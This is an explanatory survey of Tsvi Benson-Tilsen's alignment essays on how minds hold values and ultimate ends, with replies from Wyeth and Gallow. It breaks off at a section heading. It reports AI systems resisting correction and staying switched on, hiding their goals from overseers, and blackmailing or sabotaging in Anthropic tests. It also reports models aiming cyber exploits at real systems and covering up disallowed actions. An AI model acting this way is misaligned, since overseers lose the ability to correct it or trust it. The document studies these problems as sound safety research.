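# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on how minds carry values and ultimate ends

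## What determines a mind's effects on the world

The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote a long series of essays, most of them between 2022 and 2025, on what it means for a mind to have ends. He worked in agent foundations, a part of AI alignment research that uses mathematics and conceptual analysis to study what an agent is and how its goals affect its behavior. He posted the essays on a personal blog and on forums for alignment researchers, labelled much of the material as conjecture, and later corrected some of it. In a 2026 comment, he said he had left alignment research.

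### Means, ends and utility functions

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people care about. The standard formal picture of an agent gives it a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. The agent then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum is over the outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to action a leading to outcome o. The probabilities represent what the agent believes, and U represents what it wants. An agent with a different U will use the same procedure to pursue something else.

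Most of what an agent does is a means to something else. If a person saves money to buy a boat, saving is a subgoal and the boat is its supergoal, though the boat may itself be a means to sailing round the world. An ultimate end is what a mind would finally bring about if nothing limited its influence. Some subgoals, such as gaining energy, money and knowledge, help with a great many ultimate ends. Alignment researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. Staying switched on is a standard example, since an agent that is off can do little about whatever it wants. Instrumental convergence is a large part of why it is hard to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators correct it and does not work against the correction. Most ultimate ends would give an AI some reason to resist.

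### The question

In April 2023, Benson-Tilsen asked what determines a mind's effects, which he calls the fundamental question. He argues that anyone who wants to build a powerful mind with effects they choose must answer it first. He also thinks people who try to answer it tend to switch to an easier, related question and consider the original settled. He therefore rephrases the question many times, and most of the rephrasings rule out an answer that seems right but doesn't help.

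A mind's effects are the difference between the world with that mind in it and the world as it would have been without it. The size of the difference depends on the mind's strength, but Benson-Tilsen is concerned with what kind of difference it is. He also leaves out anything the mind does only as a means, because the mind can undo it later. For example, it might dig a mine and then fill it in. That leaves the direction of the mind's ultimate effects, though "direction" is a metaphor and may suggest something neater than what is there.

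One reader objected to the words "reversible" and "final", because nothing is ever reversed in a timeless picture of the universe, and everything may end in disorder anyway. Benson-Tilsen granted that "reversible" needs more explanation, but said the intuition deserves trust until someone shows it to be empty. That reply is weak, given how much the notion of an ultimate end depends on reversibility. Still, the argument that follows mostly needs only a rough distinction between what a mind does along the way and its purpose in doing it.

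Benson-Tilsen defines a mind by pointing to an example. Humanity has reshaped the face of the Earth by some route, and a mind is whatever has large effects by that same route. The size of the effects isn't enough to define a mind. "Anything with large effects" includes the whole universe, and "anything with large effects for its size" includes bombs. Raising the threshold would still include a sufficiently powerful bomb. His definition is deliberately thin. It does not include the idea that a mind searches through options, holds probabilities, or has a utility function, so anyone who wants to reason from those features has to argue for them separately.

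### Two answers that don't help

A mind's neurons or transistors, together with the data it sees and the tasks it takes on, produce all of its effects. Benson-Tilsen accepts this causal answer but sets it aside because it doesn't tell you what to change. Nearly everything in a mind influences everything else, so even a list of only the causes that matter might include most of them. If someone asks why you moved your hand in an odd way, a full record of which neurons fired contains the reason, and a clever enough reader could find it, but the person wanted to hear that you were trying to make a snapping noise. Similarly, if someone asks where in a computer the addition happens, pointing to the whole computer doesn't answer the question.

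The other answer, which is close to a tautology, is that you find out a mind's effects by running it and looking. If you could repeatedly run a mind, inspect all its effects and adjust it, you would eventually get the effects you wanted without needing a theory. But nobody can check even a function that sorts lists this way, because there are too many possible lists. With a mind that can reshape the world, the trial run itself could also change the world.

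Both answers are inadequate for a person outside the mind who wants to choose its effects, whom Benson-Tilsen calls the specifier. The question may now seem to depend on who the specifier is, but he thinks it does so less than one would expect, because any specifier, whatever effects they want, has to find structure in the mind, understand it and learn to change it. He qualifies this in a parenthesis, saying that some effects may be harder to specify than others, and that a specifier who alters the training data might need quite different knowledge from one who alters the mind's machinery directly.

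### What a useful answer has to be like

What would help the specifier is some element of the mind such that, if it were different, the mind's effects would be different. By itself this lets everything back in, since a change to almost any part of a mind changes its effects a little. Benson-Tilsen therefore wants an element that screens off the rest. Screening off is a term from probability theory. If X screens off the other details D from the effects E, then

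P(E | X, D) = P(E | X)

so that once you know X, learning more about the mind does not change your prediction of where things end up. An element like that would put the whole structure of the mind to work for one set of effects. It would also have to last, and here he contrasts it with a rule that someone hardwires into the mind to fix particular actions. A mind that can plan and modify itself will tend to find its way around such a rule, because no rule of that kind covers every way around it.

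The whole mind also passes this test, so Benson-Tilsen asks for density, meaning that the element should be small but still decisive.

Benson-Tilsen replaces "small" with "wieldy", which is closer to the property he wants. An element is wieldy if the specifier can use it to say what they want. Weights, neurons and probability distributions probably don't qualify, because they aren't the sort of thing humans care about. Someone who wants sick people to get better, for example, has no opinion about the value of a particular weight in a network. Benson-Tilsen would like a channel that takes in the specifier's values in something like their own terms, including the specifier's unfinished struggle to weigh one kind of good against another.

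He also requires that the specifier be able to know that this element determines the mind's effects. Otherwise, the specifier could set it with great care and still be wrong about what they had done.

In the textbook picture the utility function looks like just the thing, being compact, decisive and separate from everything else in the agent. Benson-Tilsen doesn't assume that real minds contain one, and he warns against expecting the answer to be any kind of object, such as a box with the utility function inside. It could be a virtue the mind holds to, or a tendency that reinforces itself, or a centre of control that keeps handing control on to a successor, or a habit of settling things by something like parliamentary debate. (In another essay he coins the words telopheme, telophore and telotect for the element that would specify the ultimate effects, the elements that would carry them out,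 and whatever builds both.)

### Minds that grow

Because an engineer needs only one mind that works, Benson-Tilsen first narrows the question to finding any mind that people could make and any way of specifying its effects. But he argues that a designer who knows how to make such a mind must also know how the specification works, so understanding minds in general has to come first. By "minds in general" he means natural minds, the kinds that are likely to exist or easy to make, rather than precariously balanced ones.

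Benson-Tilsen also narrows the question to minds that grow mostly on their own from a seed that somebody built. If an outsider instead designed and continuously governed every detail of a mind, nothing inside it would ultimately determine its effects. Such a mind would also be nearly useless, because the point of making a mind is to get understanding and plans that you didn't already have, and the easiest way to get those is to build something that finds new ideas on its own. Benson-Tilsen rejects as a shell game the answer that a mind's manufacturer specifies its effects. If the mind has no autonomy, it is of little use, and if it has autonomy, that answer doesn't explain what determines the effects of the part that works by itself.

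Benson-Tilsen originally wrote that the word "specifies" makes no sense for a fully autonomous mind, because nobody outside it does the specifying. In a later note in the text, he calls this incorrect. A mind can specify its own effects and may have to, because it starts out incoherent and must choose how to care about things in the new setting each time its concepts change as it grows.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that perhaps nothing meets these requirements, and that some minds may contain no small set of elements that determines their effects. His only support for there being an answer is that everyday talk of values and intentions, and the study of decision theory, seem to point towards one, which gives a reason to look for it but not much more.

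### Wyeth's objection

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, published *We are confused about agency* in February 2026. Agent foundations researchers often repeat the title's claim, usually as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematical work is done. Wyeth thinks, with about 65% confidence, that the claim is false. Decision theory, economics, game theory, statistics and learning theory all describe agents, using many of the same concepts, and Wyeth expects that somebody who mastered all five could already spell out most of what we need. Benson-Tilsen replied in the comments that he had searched several fields and found little. He gave the example of the fundamental question, which, as far as he could tell, almost nobody has addressed.

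Wyeth then challenged the step from one mind to minds in general, because it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to verify that an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs that they can prove correct, even though they can't verify arbitrary programs. Wyeth also doubted that the question of what determines a mind's effects has a clean answer, and compared it to asking what determines how an embryo develops or where an ecosystem is heading.

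On the first point, Benson-Tilsen agreed that one may not need to understand all minds, or even most of them, and that the claim as Wyeth read it is wrong. He defended the passage as an attempt to work through a tension: we need only one mind that works, but we probably can't design it without understanding minds somewhat more generally, though he doesn't know how much more.

Benson-Tilsen conceded much less about embryos and ecosystems. He said an embryo runs a set of narrow adaptations and won't return to its course if disturbed enough, and an ecosystem is even less able to. A mind can aim itself, at least to a large degree. It can also rewrite itself, so he infers that any element a mind tends to edit away is probably not part of its core. The core is whatever the mind converges on over time, determines its ultimate effects, and stays in place when the mind reflects on itself and makes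 changes. He uses himself as an example. He expects to change radically in the long run, but thinks he can decide now, permanently, never to torture a person pointlessly. He says somebody could undo that decision by tampering with his brain, but he would never undo it himself. This is plausible enough, though it is one person's forecast about his own future, and it doesn't show whether an outsider could put such a decision into a mind.

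The sorting function example partly supports Wyeth. A programmer can write a sorting function and prove that it works without testing it on every list or having a general theory of programs. But a sorting function stays as written, while a proof about a seed mind would have to cover whatever the seed turns into, which requires knowing which of its properties will last. Wyeth accepts something close to this, remarking that even agents with a sound theoretical justification tend to become opaque as they run, but he treats this as a problem of communication between the AI and the people around it rather than a problem about agency.

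Wyeth and Benson-Tilsen agree that the concepts for alignment don't exist yet, and disagree mainly about where to look for them. One of the puzzles Wyeth names is corrigibility, or what it means for one system to reliably allow another to correct it. But Wyeth thinks it would be a strategic mistake to study what a mind is in order to understand trust. Benson-Tilsen replies that you can't understand trust, or anything else important in a mind, until you know which parts of the mind will persist. Neither produced a worked example, such as a provably corrigible design or a property that provably survives self-modification, and it would probably take one of those to persuade the other.

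### Training values in without the theory

AI companies already train values into their models without such a theory, and their results give some evidence of how far one can get. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe experiments at Anthropic on older versions of its model Claude. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set, in which the AI only advises a user who faces a dilemma, lowered it to around 1%, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit than models trained on the lookalike dilemmas.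 In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why), mixed with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Plain language about reasons is thus a fairly wieldy channel but not yet a knowable one, because Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work and can't rule out situations where the model would still do serious harm. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, suggests that knowing may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. The team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer such problems as models do more of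 their thinking without putting it into words. Neither publication was meant to test Benson-Tilsen's essays, and the experiments concern models that researchers trained from outside, whereas his argument is about minds that go on to change themselves.

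## Whether a goal can be separated from the mind that carries it

In June 2023, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, Benson-Tilsen argued that his earlier essay had lost track of the question by asking what determines a mind's effects. That wording suggests that a mind has a part an outsider can use to steer the whole. Talk of putting a goal into an agent assumes that the agent has a place for one, and talk of pointing an agent assumes that it can go in a given direction. He wanted to know what else a mind must have before anything in it can be a goal.

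### Three terms

Benson-Tilsen coined three terms from Greek parts. The telopheme, or "goal-sayer", is the element that specifies a mind's ultimate effects. The name combines *telos*, meaning end, with the part of "blaspheme" that relates to speaking, though he admits that the Greek is probably wrong. The telophore, or "goal-bearer", is the smallest set of elements that makes the telopheme function as a telopheme, by turning what it specifies into action. The telotect, which takes its ending from "architect", is everything that builds the telophore and writes the telopheme, and it can include things outside the mind, such as the evolution that produced the mind.

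His main example is an all-powerful agent that stands outside the world it acts on. The agent has a world model, which predicts the world w(π) that would follow from each policy π, and a search procedure that picks

π* = argmax U(w(π))

where the maximum runs over all policies. Since the agent can bring about any world, it ends up making the one that U ranks highest, so U is the telopheme. U may also be dense, knowable and wieldy, as Benson-Tilsen wanted. He attaches a "big if" to wieldiness, because an outsider who wants to redirect the agent by writing in a new U needs a faithful translation from our way of describing worlds into the agent's.

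The telophore is harder to pick out. It seems to be the rest of the agent, but then you would have to understand the entire agent to know that U is its goal. So Benson-Tilsen asks for a minimal set of elements that is enough to make U the goal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would be enough.

The world model shows how this narrows things down. You don't need to know what the model contains, only that it predicts the results of the agent's policies correctly. Suppose the model holds a very general set of hypotheses, and whenever it sees evidence e it updates each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

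P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) · P(h)

Then you can tell, without following its updates, that the agent will come to true beliefs about anything that leaves evidence. (Benson-Tilsen makes an exception for "hypothetical demons", roughly, hypotheses that contain agents of their own and could take over the predictor.) Similarly, you can trust a theorem prover to reach only conclusions that follow from its axioms, even if you don't know what it will prove.

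This stretches the definition, since a set of elements has become a set of facts about elements. The minimal set also may not be unique. If a mind has two interchangeable planners and needs only one, there are two minimal sets and no obvious way to choose between them. Neither problem undermines the main idea that you can understand why a goal works in a mind without understanding everything the mind knows.

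The telophore must include more than the agent's decision theory, its rule for getting from beliefs and wants to a choice. Without a world model, that rule cannot connect a description of a good world with any particular action.

### Cases at the edges

Suppose a strong mind M is corrigible, and a human can change anything in it. If M has a telopheme, a complete description of M won't explain why the telopheme lasts, because the human could delete it at any time. The explanation also has to include the human looking at M and leaving it alone. So the telophore, whatever carries the goal, includes both M and the human.

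In *Human wanting* (2023), Benson-Tilsen describes what people want as ambiguous, often not explicit, and open to revision. He infers that an artificial general intelligence meant to serve those wants must be correctable in every part, and that it should even let the human make a change that ruins its correctability, after giving a warning.

An agent might also keep its utility function encrypted and decrypt it only while planning. The function still determines which world results, but outsiders can't read it, and they can't write a new one without learning how the rest of the agent decrypts it. Benson-Tilsen asks whether the encrypted function counts as a telopheme and leaves the question open. The answer depends on whether a telopheme only has to determine a mind's effects or must also be usable by a specifier. He raises the same doubt about goals that a mind holds only provisionally or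 has never put into words, which are far more common than encrypted ones.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should choose whichever action causes the best results. An agent that follows it can lose out when someone predicts its choice and hands out rewards in advance, because the choice can't affect a prediction already made. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the predictor looks, becoming the kind of agent that gets the reward does cause a better prediction, so under CDT it should replace CDT. Researchers call the replacement Son-of-CDT. Benson-Tilsen concludes that CDT isn't a telophore for the agent's utility function, since the agent voluntarily removes it. CDT does belong to the telotect, because it played a large part in creating the successor.

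He looks for the telophore by asking what stays in place as the mind changes itself, the same test he later gave Wyeth for a mind's core. He compares the telotect to someone who climbs a ladder and kicks it away. Once the telophore is in place, the mind would want the same thing even if it had got there by another route. But sometimes the history still helps hold the want in place. A person may want children partly because they know that evolution shaped them, and because they would like to see more of themselves in humanity. Benson-Tilsen grants that we don't have the concepts to draw tight boundaries around telophores.

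He also says that humans have no telopheme, at least not yet. He offers little direct argument for this, though it fits his account of human wanting as provisional. But he suspects that nearly all minds have a telophore, because minds that keep creating new ideas tend to become more coherent. On this picture, the machinery for pursuing a goal comes before the goal itself. He gives the example of a person who has a drive to protect their children but doesn't have any. When a child is born, the drive turns into the pursuit of that child's safety.

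### How the scheme came under strain

Benson-Tilsen later added a note that this now seemed a strange way to describe the parent. A drive that has no object yet is still a preference about which preferences to acquire, so the machinery already contains part of the goal.

In another note, he considers a mind that comes to understand the world in new terms and has to work out what its old goals mean in those terms. For example, it might infer what goals an agent with its past behavior would have had, and adopt them. He originally treated this reinterpretation as part of the telotect, the process that writes the goal. In the note he assigns it to the telopheme instead, because if the mind prefers to resolve such ambiguities in a certain way, that preference is part of what it ultimately wants. It may also be impossible to write the preference down separately, because applying it may take the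 whole mind. In that case, he says, "the telopheme idea is just confused."

Benson-Tilsen's plainest retraction came in reply to a reader who wondered whether some goals constrain the machinery that carries them, and suggested democracy, freedom, autonomy, justice, corrigibility and rationality as examples. He answered that the question showed how his concepts "don't really work." He now thought that liking a certain process, or liking a mind to have certain properties, should count as a value in its own right, and that this blurs the line between telopheme and telophore.

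The textbook agent can swap its planner for a faster one and lose nothing, because its utility function U ranks only the resulting worlds. But somebody who values democracy would lose something if a machine issued exactly the laws their parliament would have passed, because they want the parliament for its own sake as well as for what it gets done.

A defender of utility functions could let U rank entire histories, including how each decision was made. Democracy then becomes one more feature of a good history, and U is separate from the planner again. This works well enough while the concepts stay fixed. But whoever writes U would have to say in advance what counts as a democratic decision in situations nobody has imagined yet.

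### Values made from the rest of a mind

Benson-Tilsen returned to the subject in *Ah Motiva 2* (November 2025), this time without drawing sharp lines between the parts of a mind. He treats our idea of values as a starting point that we will have to revise, and he thinks an exact definition would end that revision too early. This follows the method he proposed in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), which starts from the view that we lack the concepts to think clearly enough about minds and must modify the ones we have.

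Benson-Tilsen introduced the key word, "diasystemic", in *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023) to describe how new things fit into a mind. If a mind were a language, a new word would be endosystemic because it behaves like the existing words. A change in the grammar would be diasystemic because it shifts how many existing words work together. A similar contrast in programming is between adding a function and reorganizing a whole program in a different style.

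Benson-Tilsen suggests for discussion, without asserting it, that values are essentially diasystemic. A value would then consist of aspects of all the mind's other elements, such as memories, skills and concepts, rather than being a separate element alongside them. He does assert the weaker claim that human values are diasystemic at present, which he calls "visibly true."

Benson-Tilsen's first example is friendship. You notice a friend sooner than a faint acquaintance, and if the two of you have been drifting apart, noticing the friend can bring the caring back. An activity that goes better with the friend has a similar effect, because the skills it uses have come to rely on the friend being there. These habits support each other, much as a chef's skill relies on every pan being in its usual place. Benson-Tilsen then imagines deleting all the "mere models" connected with the friend. You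 might still feel warmth when you met, but you wouldn't know whom you were looking at, and the feeling would probably fade without the old habits to draw you back in. He says a friendship could conceivably regrow from one emotional event, but that people don't usually work that way, except when they fall hard in love.

His other example is reaching for some blueberries. The circuits that control the hand work as they do because of the hand's shape. The visual system has learned to pick out blueberries and bring them to attention, and spatial memory keeps track of where the nearest ones are. An obvious objection is that the liking is really in some deeper circuit that only uses these abilities. Benson-Tilsen replies that liking blueberries requires knowing what they are, which requires having dealt with them somehow. Valuing a thing requires being able to refer to it, and that depends on hands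 and eyes or on something else that does their job.

He adds that an abstract idea doesn't remove the need for the details it abstracts from. Maxwell's equations unify Faraday's experiments, but to apply them to any one experiment you still need the calculations and connections particular to it. Similarly, a value that isn't tied to one situation still needs some way to connect to each situation that comes up.

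The blueberries argument rules out a goal that means something by itself, with no connection to the world, but it establishes less than it may seem to. Benson-Tilsen concedes that different but equally versatile hands would serve about as well, so the value needs something in the role of hands but not these particular hands. The trick he used on the world model in 2023 then seems to apply again, since an outsider might only need to know that the mind can reliably find blueberries, not how it does so.

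Benson-Tilsen also asks whether the human case is just a quirk of our origins, and whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate from its other abilities. He answers "Maybe!" He thinks that even for people, a trusted written message saying that so-and-so is a good friend could hold the value more compactly than the scattered habits do, though the reader would still need to be able to recognize that person.

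Some commenters on the February 2026 post *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency* describe human minds in a way that leaves more room for separation. One says that people seem to have a single planning system, which reasons back from outcomes to choices, while the contents of its "goal slot" change from moment to moment. Another, who spent a couple of decades in computational cognitive neuroscience, agrees, saying that planning relies heavily on the brain's tightly connected higher areas, which can handle only one piece of strategizing at a time, though all the evidence is indirect. Others disagree, and one describes going to bed as a vote between drives to put off tomorrow and drives to make tomorrow go well. Defenders of the single planner accept that drives compete in parallel, but say they do so through fairly simple associations, with little or no planning of their own.

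If the single-planner view is right, people do have something like a slot, but the goals that pass through it are mostly ones such as getting coffee or making dinner. A person's ultimate ends would have to lie in whatever determines which goals enter the slot. The commenter who proposed the view describes that only as a "background watcher process", and this process could be as spread out as Benson-Tilsen thinks friendship is.

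### Valuing a process

A process value is a value about how a mind should decide things or change itself. Benson-Tilsen's example is wanting a parliament to make decisions, with people discussing a problem, trying to persuade each other, and negotiating a plan under agreed rules. This value leaves the parliament to decide the size of the budget, what should be illegal, and any other questions that come up later.

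This is also his answer to the idea of ranking entire histories. Once the parliament had decided, you could construct a ranking of possible worlds to match its decisions. To have the ranking in advance, you might need to simulate the full proceedings, and you would need a language for describing worlds in terms that nobody has thought of yet.

He then argues that a process value can last only if it stays open to new ways of thinking. Suppose a parliament can't understand a new technology that is strong enough to shift power elsewhere. The parliament may still handle every matter brought before it, and from the inside nothing seems to be missing. Meanwhile, other values use the technology and, having no reason to hand control back, eventually replace the parliament. The same could happen inside a single mind, with a new way of thinking in place of the technology. Banning the new way of thinking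 wouldn't help, because enforcing the ban would require understanding it well enough to recognize it in disguise.

The weak step is the claim that the other values give no reason to hand control back. They might give one if doing so were part of a bargain that still benefited them, or if they included a preference for parliaments. The argument also covers only process values that survive as a mind keeps growing, and many people may hold values that wouldn't survive.

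Benson-Tilsen says that the parliamentary value is "not really" diasystemic. He compares it to a table that touches everything resting on it but isn't made of those things. This counts against his own proposition, which was meant to cover every value. He also asks whether reference is essentially diasystemic, but never says that it is. He asserts that reference and stable process values are both "transsystemic", meaning that they point from inside a mind to things it hasn't encountered yet. Curiosity about ants is transsystemic because it drives you to learn things that may change your idea of an ant.

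Benson-Tilsen is more definite about values that come from a mind interpreting itself. Someone who decides that God gave them a voice so that they could sing has built a new value around one aspect of the voice, its use as an instrument. If they interpret the rest of themselves in the same way, the new values will span many of the old parts. He counts corrigibility among these values. A corrigible mind that arrives at a plan treats both the plan and its own sense that the plan is good as the work of people who were trying to build a helper and may have made mistakes. It would be hard to keep such a value separate from the planner, because the value is partly about the planner.

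## Whether ultimate ends can be read from behaviour

In December 2022, Benson-Tilsen argued that watching what a mind does may reveal much less about its ultimate ends than people expect. His first example is a farmer who turns the earth, sows seed, pulls up weeds, sprays for pests and fences out wild animals. With each step an observer can be surer that the farmer wants to grow crops, but still won't know whether the farmer plans to eat them or sell them. He means the argument to cover thinking as well as outward action, so it would apply even to an observer who could see which questions a mind asks and which concepts it uses.

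### Working back from a subgoal

Benson-Tilsen calls all the goals that growing crops could plausibly serve its motivator set. The observer wants to know which of them the farmer has. Let H1 be the hypothesis that the farmer wants to sell the crops, H2 that the farmer wants to eat them, and G the farming that the observer has seen. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H1 | G) / P(H2 | G) = [P(G | H1) / P(G | H2)] × P(H1) / P(H2)

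If the farmer would do exactly the same work either way, the ratio in brackets is 1, and the observer ends with the odds they started with, however long they watch. If the farmer plants forty acres of a single crop, and that is eight times as likely from someone who means to sell, even odds become 8 to 1. (The numbers are only an illustration, and Benson-Tilsen makes the argument in words.)

He lists several ways in which a subgoal can still be informative:

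- Pursuing a goal is evidence for the ends it is useful for, and weak evidence against other ends.
- It is also evidence against any end that the goal would damage. A farmer who wanted above all not to feed a hated regime wouldn't grow crops that the regime could seize.
- The particular version of the goal may suit one end better than another, as with the forty acres.
- The steps along the way may help or damage other ends. Someone who sprays for pests probably isn't trying to protect insects.
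- The way an agent works may show what sort of agent it is. For example, one that can turn big-picture considerations into detailed plans may be more likely to have ambitious ends. Benson-Tilsen treats this as a placeholder for whatever else an observer might pick up, and suspects that a mind able to inspect and change itself would give less away like this.

### Why some subgoals give little away

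A goal is fungible if its different versions can replace one another with little effort or loss. One piece of gold does the same jobs as another. Forms of energy do different jobs, but one can be converted into another. A person can eat butter, for example, and then crank a small generator to charge a phone. A carpenter who has maple instead of cherry can adapt the design to the wood. The more fungible a goal is, the less an observer learns from which version someone pursues. By contrast, a traveler who changes a few hundred dollars into the local currency is probably about to make small purchases nearby, because local money is much more convenient for that.

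A goal is canonical if it has only one form, or very few. Many mathematical concepts are nearly canonical. Two people who need complex numbers for unrelated reasons will learn the same complex numbers, so an observer can't infer their reasons from which version they learned. Canonical goals also tend to have larger motivator sets, because many different purposes lead to the same goal.

Benson-Tilsen defines convergent subgoals as those with large motivator sets. He adds that the goal must be a natural one, since otherwise "do anything involving electricity" would qualify. Learning that an agent wants money or knowledge therefore rules out few ultimate ends, and because such goals also tend to be fungible or canonical, learning which version it pursues adds little. The observer is left with three sources of information: which ends the subgoal would damage, which ends the intermediate steps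 would help or damage, and what the agent's way of working reveals. These can still reveal a lot. If an AI got computing power by breaking into other people's servers, you would learn something about how much it cared for their owners, even though almost any agent could use the computing power.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that goals can become more fungible over time. A medieval farmer had little use for the general idea of energy, because he couldn't heat his house with his ox or grind wheat with sunlight. Anyone who would gain from converting one form into another has a reason to make the conversion easier, and each success gives more people a reason to extend it. Energy, computing power and money all seem to have become more fungible in this way, though he grants that money may be peculiar to humans. If he is right, an agent's choice of which version of a goal to pursue reveals less about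 its ultimate ends as technology improves.

### The inspection paradox

He then argues that an agent's subgoals will tend to be widely shared ones, and explains why with a puzzle about buses. The buses arrive at random, six minutes apart on average, while passengers turn up at a steady rate. A bus that comes after a gap of more than six minutes is overcrowded. About 37% (1/e) of the gaps are that long, but about 74% (2/e) of the passengers arrive during one of them, because more people turn up in a longer gap. So the company can truthfully say that most of its buses aren't overcrowded, even though most passengers ride on one that is.

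Shared subgoals can be a small fraction of all distinct subgoals and still make up much of what an observer sees. If ten agents have ten different ends, and each has one subgoal common to all of them and one of its own, then only 1 of the 11 distinct subgoals is shared. But someone who picks an agent at random and notices one of its two subgoals has an even chance of seeing the shared one, which doesn't help identify that agent's end.

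How much this matters depends on how many subgoals each agent has of its own. If each of the ten agents had nine, the shared subgoal would be 1 of 91 distinct subgoals but 10 of the 100 held across all the agents. It would still come up more often than a list of distinct subgoals suggests, but most of what each agent did would be peculiar to that agent. The paradox therefore doesn't show that agents with different ends behave mostly alike. Benson-Tilsen needs a further claim to show that, about how far an agent can get by pursuing shared subgoals.

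### How far shared subgoals can go

Possibilizing an outcome means making it possible, for instance by having the ideas it requires, rather than carrying it out. A competitive speed-cuber possibilizes solving a Rubik's cube by working out the moves, then carries out the solution by turning the faces. An engineer who designs a machine possibilizes the work it will do, and building the machine falls between designing and using it. Benson-Tilsen grants that the distinction may not be principled.

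Benson-Tilsen conjectures that agents could mostly possibilize most ends using only highly convergent subgoals. He offers intuitions for this but no proof. One is that most of possibilizing is having ideas, and ideas tend to be useful for many purposes. He also mentions Turing completeness, the property that lets one general-purpose computer run any program. He cites the physicist Eugene Wigner's observation that physicists came to need concepts that mathematicians had developed for their beauty and for the clever arguments they allow, and the architect Christopher Alexander's argument that buildings come mostly from compact sets of reusable patterns. Benson-Tilsen says that he got tired before writing this part, and that it is less thought out than the rest though probably the most important.

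These intuitions make it plausible that agents share general tools, but they are less informative about how much work remains once an agent has those tools. A hospital and a prison require much the same materials and engineering, but an observer can tell their floor plans apart well before the builders pour the foundations. How much warning an observer gets depends on how late the distinctive work begins and how long it takes, and Benson-Tilsen has no estimate of either.

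### Ends that stay out of sight

A mind's behaviour could fail to reveal its ultimate end even if the mind did nothing to hide it. If the end is ambitious and nobody is likely to spoil it permanently in the meantime, the mind may spend almost all its time gaining influence, which it can do entirely through convergent subgoals.

A mind may also do most of its detailed thinking without reference to its ultimate end, because constant checking is wasteful. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, a page from a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips and builds interstellar probes to find more matter. By the time it is laying rails for a cart of titanium, it can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. Someone who saw only its reasoning about rails would find no mention of paperclips. But a competent planner has to check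 choices with large distant consequences against its final goal, such as whether to build a separate superintelligence that only wants to lay rails. An observer who could find those choices would have a good place to look for the goal.

Ultimate ends are also hard to read from behaviour because people best understand activity that serves things they care about themselves. Someone who had never heard of complex numbers, for example, would struggle to interpret a mathematician obsessed with the Riemann hypothesis. The most distinctive parts of a strange mind's values will therefore tend to show up in the behaviour that people find hardest to interpret.

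An agent might also hide its ultimate end, either because it expects interference or because training penalized signs of a goal without removing the goal. Benson-Tilsen expects convergent subgoals to make hiding it easier, since an agent the overseer would approve of would probably pursue many of the same subgoals.

One commenter compared this to a popular view of China's foreign policy, that China builds up influence and resources while keeping its strategic goals in the background, and asked whether such a strategy would count as misalignment in an AI. Benson-Tilsen answered that it needn't, and that a corrigible AI would probably look a lot like this. It would gain the ability to affect the world, avoid irreversible decisions, and wait for its overseer to say what to do with that ability. If so, seeing an AI gather influence in this way would be little evidence for or against its being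 corrigible. Benson-Tilsen added that this makes the idea of an ultimate intent unclear, because if you can't discern it from behavior, it isn't obvious how else you could. A reply in the thread suggested that you would need the AI's whole training history and a detailed map of its internals throughout training.

### How much convergence the argument requires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that there are as many convergent subgoals as alignment researchers suppose. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. These desires form a utility function D over possible worlds W, and the agent maximizes expected utility.

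Between any two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either. With three or more acts, a bias can appear. If the numbers D(W) are independent draws from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of an act A has standard deviation

σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. An act that is certain to lead to one world has a standard deviation of σ, while an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability has only σ/2. The wider the spread, the more likely an act is to come out best (or worst), so the agent leans somewhat towards acts that leave less to chance.

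Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day the agent can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. It will probably wait on the first day, because it would stop only if it preferred the first prize to every later one. But Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. The bias towards later choices can even work against survival. An agent with random desires is more likely to play Russian roulette than to refuse if surviving leads to further choices and refusing ends the game.

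This leaves part of Benson-Tilsen's argument intact. If two ends lead to the same behaviour, an observer can't tell them apart, whatever other conceivable agents would do. Someone who wonders whether an AI is gathering resources to help people or to control them has this problem even if most possible minds have no interest in resources.

Benson-Tilsen's broader claims, that agents' subgoals overlap heavily and that shared subgoals can take most agents most of the way to their ends, need more convergence than Gallow finds. But random desires are a severe test, because they can concern anything, including a preference not to interrupt a current activity to collect resources. Gallow notes that an earlier formal paper by Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that agents have no such preferences. Gallow also accepts as fair, but sets aside, the concern that an AI trained for a task is more likely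 to want to do that task than to want something random. So the broader claims depend on which ends real minds tend to have, and neither randomly drawn desires nor Benson-Tilsen's intuitions can settle that.

### Changing the circumstances

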